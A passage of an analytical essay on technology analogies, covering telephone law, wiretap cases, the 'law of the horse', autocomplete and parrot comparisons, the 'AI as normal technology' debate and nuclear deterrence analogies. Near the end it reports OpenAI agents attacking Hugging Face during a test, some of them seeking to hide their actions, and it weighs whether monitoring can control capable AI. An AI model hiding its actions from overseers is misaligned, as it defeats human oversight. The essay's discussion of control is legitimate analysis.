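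Students also chose, from three prints of a flowering tree, the one closest to what they expected the product to produce. The blurriest print scored 1 and the sharpest 3. In the first experiment, students who had looked among the cameras averaged about 1.8, and those who had looked among the computer accessories averaged about 1.4. This fits the argument that students who saw the product as a camera expected it to take sharp pictures because other cameras did. But those cameras owed their sharpness largely to film, which the new product didn't use.

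Whether the label *caused* these expectations is less clear. Chance decided which advertisement a student saw first, but the students themselves chose the department, and someone who already expected sharp pictures might have chosen the cameras for that reason. Moreau and colleagues report expectations by department and not by which advertisement came first. Even if the department explains the whole difference, the effect of the label would be small. Among students who marked the plan after one advertisement, seeing the camera version raised the share who chose the cameras by 42 points, and choosing the cameras went with expectations 0.45 higher:

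$0.42 \times 0.45 \approx 0.19$

That is about a fifth of the distance between one print and the next.

The more specific advertisements in the second experiment may have helped people use both categories, but the shop plan doesn't show this. The gap after both advertisements was 26 points, slightly larger than in the first experiment, and it fell short of statistical significance only because fewer people took part. Moreau and colleagues concede that this result makes it hard to draw their conclusion. The students' expectations are better evidence. Those who marked the plan after one advertisement and then saw the other expected almost the same quality whichever department they had marked (1.55 and 1.50). The second advertisement seems to have changed their expectations once it specified the feature it described.

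### When knowledge of the old product gets in the way

Expertise in an existing product can make it harder to understand an innovation that breaks with it. Moreau, Lehmann and Markman reported two experiments on this in *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (2001). When an innovation modestly improved a familiar product, experts understood it better than novices, saw more benefit in it and liked it more. When it broke with the familiar product, all three results reversed. Experts responded better to such innovations if they also had relevant knowledge from a second field, as a photographer who also knew computers would have with a digital camera.

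Experts may pay too little attention to new products. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people who knew more beforehand learned less about a new product, whether the researchers gave them that knowledge or they already had it. The better-informed people could have learned more, but they went wrong when they first took in the information rather than when they tried to recall it. If inattention is the cause, convincing experts that a product is really new may solve much of the problem.

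Expertise doesn't always have this effect. IESE Insight describes patent research that found inventors who built on their own accumulated knowledge of a field produced more influential and more novel technology. A patent counted as novel if it combined technical elements that nobody had combined before. An inventor has to work out how the new thing differs from the old one, whereas a shopper doesn't need to notice the difference. Judges and regulators may be in either position, depending on how closely the case requires them to examine the technology.

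### Was the telephone a telegraph?

The Telegraph Act 1869 gave Britain's Postmaster-General a monopoly on transmitting telegrams. When the Edison Telephone Company began business in London ten years later, the Attorney-General went to court to stop it from infringing the monopoly.

Eminent scientists testified that the telephone was something new. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had written an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but in *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, he insisted that he had never meant it to include Bell's or Edison's telephones. The physicist John Tyndall agreed in *Legal Testimony, John Tyndall, January 28th, 1880*, and added that scientists had not contemplated such a device before Bell and Edison. Two other scientists, John Gladstone and George Foster, also said that a telephone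 was not a telegraph. Foster argued that the word "telegraph" had not covered such a device when Parliament passed the legislation.

The Act defined a telegraph to include "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals", according to the case summary *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*. Edison's company argued that an Act could not apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it. The court disagreed, and *Classifying Communications Services* quotes its holding that Edison's telephone was a telegraph, although nobody had invented or contemplated it when the Act was passed.

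Mr Justice Stephen first had to establish how a telephone works. If it carried the voice itself down the line, as a speaking trumpet does, it might fall outside the definition of a telegraph. But sound takes about 29 seconds to travel ten kilometres through air, and a telephone has no such delay, so it must send electricity along the wire and reproduce the sound at the far end.

The state's telegraph monopoly covered the use of electric signals to carry messages, and the telephone used them. The telephone also fell within the monopoly's purpose, because the state had recently bought out the private telegraph companies, and a rival that carried messages just as quickly threatened its telegraph revenue. The scientists were right that the telephone was new, but the rule did not depend on what was new about it. Whether a state monopoly was good for telephony is a separate question, since a rule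 can apply to a new technology and still be a bad rule.

The decision doesn't make a telephone a telegraph for every purpose. A rule requiring telegraph clerks to keep a copy of each message, for example, would not fit telephone calls, which don't pass through a clerk in writing. Sir Mark Stewart, a member of Parliament, seems to have seen the difference. In 1898, according to Hansard, he asked whether any court had held a telephone to be equivalent to a telegraph for any purpose other than the monopoly. The minister cited the Edison case in reply, but that case was about the monopoly.

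### Wiretaps and the idea of trespass

During Prohibition, Roy Olmstead ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle. Federal agents tapped eight telephones without a warrant for nearly five months and filled 775 typed pages with notes on the calls. They attached their wires in the streets and in the basement of a large office building, without trespassing on any of the defendants' property.

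The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that federal agents who tapped telephone lines had not searched anything. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the agents had only listened, and that a person who installs a telephone "intends to project his voice to those quite outside". His description resembles the comparison to a speaking trumpet that Stephen had rejected 48 years earlier, though Taft's conclusion did not depend on the physics of the telephone.

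The rule that officers may listen as long as they don't enter had worked tolerably well for ordinary eavesdropping. People who wanted privacy could shut the window, lower their voices or check who was nearby. This control over who might overhear is the best candidate for $P$. People on the telephone lacked it, since they couldn't inspect miles of wire. Justice Brandeis, in dissent, thought a sealed letter was the better comparison, and the Court had said in 1878 that officers need a warrant to open one in the mail. He considered a wiretap worse than opening letters because it exposes everyone who calls the line or is called from it, whatever they talk about.

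Taft had a reasonable reply. If the amendment protects material things, as its list of houses, papers and effects suggests, then $P$ is physical intrusion and the Court classified wiretapping correctly. He added that Congress could make telephone messages secret by passing a law, and in 1934 it restricted wiretapping.

Later cases show that physical intrusion was an awkward test, because people could lose their privacy with or without it. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents held a sensitive listening device against the wall of an office, and the Court found no search. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police pushed a microphone with a spike through a party wall until it touched a heating duct, and the Court ruled against them because they had intruded into the house.

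The Court gave up the old view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had recorded Charles Katz passing on gambling information from a public telephone box in Los Angeles, using a device fixed to the outside of the box without penetrating it. Justice Stewart wrote for a seven-to-one majority that the amendment protects people and not places, and that a caller who shuts the door and pays for the call may assume that nobody is broadcasting the conversation to the world. The test became whether a person could justifiably rely on privacy. A search no longer requires physical intrusion, but intrusion still counts, as the Court made clear in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a tracker to a car.

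Everyone in these cases understood how the devices worked. The justices disagreed about the second step, which is identifying the property on which the protection depends. The facts can establish whether a wiretap involves physical entry, but deciding whether the Fourth Amendment is about physical entry requires interpretation. The definition of misclassification therefore can't settle the disagreement by itself, because calling *Olmstead* a misclassification assumes that Brandeis's interpretation was right.

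The justices also disagreed about how new the problem was. Justice Black, the lone dissenter in *Katz*, called wiretapping a form of eavesdropping, an old practice that the amendment's framers knew about and could have prohibited if they had wanted to. Stewart pointed to the role the public telephone had come to play in private life. On his account, the old rule fitted worse as people held more of their private conversations by telephone, even if the tapping technology stayed the same.

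### The law of the horse

The opposite error is to demand new rules for something that the old ones already handle. The best-known warning against it is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, by the federal judge Easterbrook (1996). A dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud that it offered no course in the law of the horse. Legal cases arise from selling horses, racing them, treating their illnesses and being kicked by them, but a student who reads only the cases about kicks will not learn the law of injuries well. Easterbrook thought that "cyberspace" was the same sort of subject, and that lawyers should develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

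He gave two main reasons. First, most behaviour online was easy to classify under existing principles. Computers made copying cheaper, as the printing press and the photocopier had done, and "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". Second, he said, lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and his own knowledge would be out of date within five years. He pointed out that lawyers had not yet worked out how much researchers could photocopy, so they had little hope of tailoring good rules to a technology that changed much faster.

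The argument from ignorance counts against old rules as well as new ones, because a judge who doesn't understand a network can neither design a rule for it nor tell whether it has $P$. A change in cost, even if it is only a change of degree, can remove the property that a rule depends on. For instance, if a ban on copying works mainly because few people own a press, cheaper presses could make it ineffective.

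Easterbrook did propose some changes. He thought that internet domain names needed new property rights because they differed from trademarks. A business acquires a trademark only by using it, whereas anyone could register a domain name first and leave it unused, or fill it with satire, as someone had done with clinton96.org. He also wanted every file to carry its own terms for copying, which programs would read and enforce automatically.

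Lessig heard the speech on which the article was based and replied by asking what online regulation could teach about regulation in general. He listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the physical or technical design of a place. A wall, for example, prevents snooping even where no law forbids it. Online, the architecture is software and hardware, which people can change much more easily than they can move a wall.

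Privacy was his second example. A customer would notice if a guard wrote down her name and an assistant followed her round the shop with a stopwatch, and she could leave. An online shop can do the equivalent without her noticing. Staying in a shop can count as accepting its surveillance only if the customer can see it. Lawmakers can respond by changing the rule, or by requiring sites to make the tracking visible, as it would be in a physical shop.

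Easterbrook and Lessig disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Easterbrook's self-describing files are a good example of what Lessig meant by regulating through architecture. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig accepts Easterbrook's standard, that law schools should teach subjects that illuminate the whole of law, and says explicitly that he is not defending the law of the horse. He claims only that cyberspace meets the standard. His examples show that some old rules failed online, which is compatible with Easterbrook's view that most of them worked.

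### Why neither error can be presumed

Every new technology resembles older ones in some ways and differs in others, so someone who wants to show that it is familiar or unprecedented can always find evidence. The people who make these claims also tend to have something at stake. The Edison company would have escaped a monopoly if the law had treated the telephone as a new technology, and the government in *Olmstead* benefited from treating a wiretap as ordinary listening.

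Nobody seems to have counted which error is more common, and famous cases are a poor sample. Old rules often succeed without drawing attention. When someone commits fraud by email, a court can apply the law of fraud, and few people remember the case. Some failures are also easy to miss, since a customer who doesn't know that a shop is tracking her will not sue. Checks on particular rules therefore have to override any general presumption, including the presumption that AI is a normal technology and the presumption that it is like nothing before it.

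When the checks leave real doubt, the harm a mistake would do matters more than how new the technology seems. Easterbrook advised lawmakers to begin with arrangements that are easy to reverse, since they will probably make mistakes. This is sensible for domain names, which a registry can reassign, but it helps less when the harm is hard to undo. For example, *Katz* changed the law 39 years after *Olmstead*, long after Roy Olmstead had served his sentence.

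## Comparisons that make AI ordinary: tool, autocomplete, normal technology

When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans what AI is like, "tool" and "brain" tied as the most common answers. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, and if it breaks a window, people blame whoever was holding it. People who call AI a tool usually expect both to be true of AI. Researchers have proposed more specific comparisons that also make AI seem familiar. The best of these imply claims about what AI can do and how quickly it will change things, so evidence can count for or against them.

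### Parrots and autocomplete

A language model takes some text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next:

$P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{t-1})$

A chatbot writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating this. A phone keyboard suggests words on the same principle, so people who want to make a chatbot seem less impressive call it autocomplete.

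*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot can say "it's raining" without having looked outside. Bender and colleagues worried that readers would supply the meaning themselves and credit the machine with it.

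Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU*, using a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, until it can impersonate one of the islanders. But it has never seen anything on land, so when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

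These comparisons explained a good deal about the models of 2021 to 2023. Chatbots often invented references, because a reference to an article that doesn't exist can be as probable a string of words as a real one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, reports a subtler example. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. A program that just followed the cipher's steps would do equally well on both. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was much more accurate overall but still did better on likely answers, so "autocomplete" remained a useful guide to where mistakes would occur.

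The claim about meaning is harder to defend. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found a record inside the model of which player held each square. When they altered that record, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which suggests that it had learned something that worked like a board from text alone. Bender and Koller could answer that no amount of text determines the state of the world as completely as a list of moves determines an Othello position.

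The parrot metaphor fits later results in mathematics poorly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Even if the model recombined pieces of existing proofs, mathematicians do that too, so calling it a "parrot" in this sense no longer implies much of a limit on what it can do.

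Training has also changed. Developers still begin by teaching a model to predict text, but they then have it practise on problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. "Autocomplete" still describes how the output appears, one token at a time. But people usually infer from the word that the system can only repeat what is common in its training data, which assumes that the model learned only to imitate. Newer systems do not learn only by imitation, so drawing that inference about them counts as misclassification under the test.

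Calling a model "autocomplete" gives little reassurance that it is safe. If a developer connects a text predictor to a program that runs the commands it writes, a likely next line can be a command that deletes a file. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also produced their commands one token at a time.

### Like print or markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that other people have gathered. The market price of wheat condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows all of it. A large model condenses an enormous quantity of text and images and, like a price, loses a lot of information. Farrell and his coauthors therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether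 a large model is an intelligent agent.

This comparison raises questions about power and money, such as who profits when a model summarises a newspaper's reporting and whether everyone will read the same bland prose. It doesn't imply that AI is harmless, since print spread religious hatred and markets crash.

Gopnik had earlier evidence that the models of the time transmitted knowledge better than they innovated. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, but the models did so less reliably. Later mathematical results weaken the general claim that models cannot innovate, but the comparison with print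 and markets doesn't depend on that claim, because a model could prove new theorems and still draw on knowledge that people had accumulated.

Agents are a bigger problem for the library comparison. A library doesn't carry out tasks on its own, so the comparison doesn't help much in understanding what happens when a company gives a model a goal and access to a network. Farrell and Shalizi offered a partial answer in 2023, when they argued that markets and bureaucracies are already vast, inhuman systems that people have learned to live with. These systems do produce results that nobody intended.

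In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell compares several of these images and argues that whether people see a model as a mind or as something like a store of human writing affects how they use it, how scientists study it and how the law treats it. For example, researchers who think of a model as a mind may give it exams designed for people. A person who passes the bar exam usually has other skills that lawyers need, but nobody can assume this of a language model.

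### What "normal technology" means

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same complaint about the bar exam in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay has become the most influential case for treating AI as something familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still bring enormous change. They reject treating AI as a separate species that is autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

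In "AI as Normal Technology", the phrase "normal technology" combines a description of current AI as a tool, a prediction that AI's effects will take decades and that people will stay in control, and a prescription to treat AI as societies have treated other powerful technologies, without drastic intervention. A reader can accept one of these and reject another. The prescription may also help make the prediction true, because people who insist on controlling a technology are more likely to keep control of it.

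A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, predicts that the label "normal technology" will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "normal" the wrong word for a future in which machines could take over much of human work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to contrast their view with the view that AI is exceptional.

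### From a method to a redesigned factory

Their argument about speed depends on separating AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from the use people make of the products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
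| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | The gap between being capable and being reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concern about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

A sudden advance in the first row doesn't remove the obstacles in the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped a great deal when the tool was tested on old records, but a warning comes too late if the doctor has already prescribed them.

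Electricity is their main historical comparison. The economist Paul David showed that dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) explains that in the 1920s they began to give each machine its own motor, which allowed lighter, single-storey buildings laid out to suit the work. Even then, architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory. The IMF (2025) describes similar delays with steam, which moved workers into factories, and with computers, which changed how firms ran their offices.

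This is a good analogy by Gentner's standards because it carries over a causal chain in which the gains depend on reorganisation, which takes time. But AI differs from electricity in at least two ways that suggest a shorter delay, though not how much shorter. A chatbot reaches any phone at once, without the wires and new motors that electricity needed. AI can also write some of the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, whereas a dynamo couldn't help to redesign the factory.

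The comparison also supports only half of the thesis. It is evidence about how long economic change takes but has little bearing on whether people will stay in control of AI, since deception by the machine was not a concern with dynamos. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

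### Control and resilience

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its safety argument on a distinction between intelligence and power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. It argues that people are powerful because they use tools, and that better AI gives them better tools. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the paper with Sayash Kapoor, expects most future work to be specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change he compares to the Industrial Revolution. He warns against predictions of mass job losses, citing Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades.

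In this account, developers can control an AI system without making it share human values. They can audit it before release, monitor it afterwards and give it access only to what it needs for the task. Narayanan and Kapoor compare misuse to phishing (emails that trick people into revealing passwords). The best defences are filters, safer browsers and training for users, because software that refused to write suspicious emails would also obstruct honest people.

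Their policy is *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four groups of measures:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity for defence
- steps that help however AI develops
- steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control

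Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it concentrates power and leaves everyone relying on a single barrier.

### "Profoundly abnormal"

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's members dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.

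They first dispute the claim that adoption will be slow. They say that hospitals are cautious but that the most aggressive users set the pace, and they cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. They care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs nobody's permission to use its own model for research, so the kinds of delays that slowed the adoption of electricity would hardly affect it.

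They also doubt that there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars took two decades of cautious road tests, but a teenager can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so they argue that AI that learned as efficiently would need far less testing. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Still, it shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take decades of driving.

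On superintelligence, the AI Futures Project replies that a concept can be vague in borderline cases and still be clear in extreme ones. Philosophers could argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human performance so far should be the limit of what is possible.

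The disagreement about control matters most for risk. The AI Futures Project accepts auditing and monitoring for early systems but thinks they will fail against a much more capable one. It compares the problem to espionage, where even an agency with excellent computer security has to worry that an employee is working for the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to a phishing email suggests filters as the remedy, while the comparison to a spy suggests vetting. The right remedy depends on whether AI systems will plan around the safeguards, which can't be determined from either comparison.

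The last two disputes concern uncertain and distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that many people dismissed COVID-19 as speculative in early 2020. It adds that the erosion of social trust by AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about, is no less speculative. This seems right, and it weakens the case for setting misalignment aside as speculative. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it futile to plan for what comes after the world they describe, as it would have been to plan for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their critics reply that a crisis 50 years away would still deserve some preparation.

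### What Narayanan and Kapoor answered

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought the two sides disagreed about what the dispute was. The AI Futures Project regards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI) as the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie mostly outside the systems. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

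They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much the result depends on what a survey counts as use.

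In the same guide, they call their core thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That is fair if the thesis is only that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, but the same text also makes the stronger claim that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Readers who accept the first claim because it sounds obvious may accept the second too.

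In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed with them about jobs but considered the risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument about misuse never relied on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. The risk of misuse, they argued, depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

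Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such programs have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anybody could download them. Defenders used them too, and had fuller access to their own systems than attackers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They accept that restricting access to a model may help briefly, though they expect freely available models to catch up within months. Resilience also requires a government that can pass laws, fund agencies and coordinate them, and they don't think the United States is good at this.

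### The evidence up to late 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose steadily from 18% to 22% in eight months on an unchanged Census Bureau survey question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Adoption grew much more slowly than AI's capabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it isn't obviously slow compared with electricity. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened. The two measures differ, however, because a firm can count as an AI user even if it has barely changed how it works.

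The difference between using AI at all and using it a lot also affects figures for individuals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI yields about 25% more than an hour without it:

$3.5\% \times 0.25 = 0.875\%$

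The number of people using AI has grown much faster than the share of firms using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that it had only 200 million a year later, which they took as a sign that growth had slowed once curious early users had tried it. But the slowdown did not last, as OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. These numbers are still consistent with their broader argument, because having access to AI is not the same as changing how one works, but they can no longer cite the early slowdown as evidence for it.

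Slow adoption by firms doesn't refute the AI Futures Project either, since its scenario depends on what happens inside the laboratories. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow institutional adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". The laboratories' own reports are therefore better evidence in this dispute than the Census figures.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented on that report that this way of working took off at OpenAI in 2026,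 as it did almost everywhere. Help Net Security reported that people still set the research priorities and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Outside the companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Both sides expected automation in AI research to increase gradually, but the AI Futures Project had pointed out that a mountain can be continuous and still too steep to ski down. If the ratings are reliable, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, and it fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement a year earlier that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. It doesn't show that AI is now improving itself at an accelerating rate. A company could automate a quarter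 of its research and progress no faster, for instance because its experiments still have to wait for scarce computer chips.

Recent findings cast some doubt on the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity is not acting against one's own interests. Their prediction as worded would then stand, but the findings would still be hard to reconcile with their more general view that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

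The break-in at Hugging Face most strongly challenges the idea that control will be easy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any release. The attack can be seen as an ordinary failure of computer security, with ordinary remedies such as better isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI did contain the agents. But some of the agents also looked for ways to hide their actions, which fits the spy comparison better than the phishing one. Narayanan and Kapoor's view will gain support if such incidents become rare as companies improve their monitoring, and will be much weaker if the incidents continue in well-monitored systems.

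A rapid rise in productivity across many industries within a few years, without the long reorganisation that electricity required, would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument. The AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each leading laboratory will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated staff. If that happens and AI research still advances at roughly its old pace, the AI Futures Project will have to explain why, and the external bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be the obvious reason.

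## Comparisons that make AI dangerous: nuclear weapons, evolution, a new species

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also explain it through much older things. They compare it to nuclear weapons to argue that governments should control it, to natural selection to argue that developers won't get the AI they intend, and to a new species to argue that humans could lose their power over the planet.

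### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranks AI with other dangers without claiming that it works like a bomb or a germ. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further and puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers who believe the headline will probably place AI higher on Slovic's dread dimension, but they won't learn from it how AI might kill people.

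Eight days earlier, as Quartz reported, three founders of OpenAI had proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for regulating superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that a similar body inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and restrict how its owners use it. They thought tracking computing power and energy could make this workable.

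Altman and colleagues also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, which they said would take "something like a global surveillance regime". They reasoned that the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying. But both trends would also make inspection harder. If a dangerous project needs an enormous datacentre today but only an ordinary one in ten years, inspectors will have to watch more buildings every year.

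*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows the most from the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject comparisons with electricity, software and the printing press because these "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". That is an odd test for an analogy, because someone who doubts that AI threatens national security would first want to know how AI works like a weapon.

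Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal concerns a country that is close to building superintelligence. Losing control of the system would endanger everyone, and keeping control would let the country dominate its rivals, so the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way. A country that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a nuclear reply. Sabotage could begin with spying and quiet tampering with a training run. If that failed, rivals could openly attack a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it.

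Their advice on keeping the standoff stable also comes from the Cold War. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable, and AI powers should likewise agree not to fortify their datacentres. Governments should also put datacentres far from cities, as they did with missile silos.

MAD deters countries from *using* a weapon, however, while MAIM has to deter them from *building* one. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a country gains $G$ if its plan succeeds and loses $L$ if its rivals respond effectively, which they do with probability $q$. The plan is a bad bet when

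$qL > (1-q)G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \dfrac{G}{G+L}$

A nuclear attacker risks its own cities, so its potential loss, $L$, is much larger than its potential gain, $G$. If $L$ is 20 times $G$, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. A country racing towards superintelligence risks some datacentres for a chance to dominate the world. If $G$ is 20 times $L$, deterring it requires about a 95% chance that its rivals would stop it in time.

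Hendrycks and colleagues think $q$ is high. Datacentres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also raise $L$ by threatening things unrelated to AI, which would make the threat more like MAD but also more dangerous to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising strategies but warns of military escalation. If AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

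Efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's enrichment equipment. China still tested a bomb in 1964, and Iran continued to enrich uranium. These cases suggest that sabotage delays a programme, and *Against racing to AGI* expects the same of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim much more, since they say the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

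### Is a chip like uranium?

Proposals to inspect AI or to keep it from terrorists depend on a different part of the nuclear comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI chips now have the strategic importance uranium had. The table compares four properties that make nuclear controls workable.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
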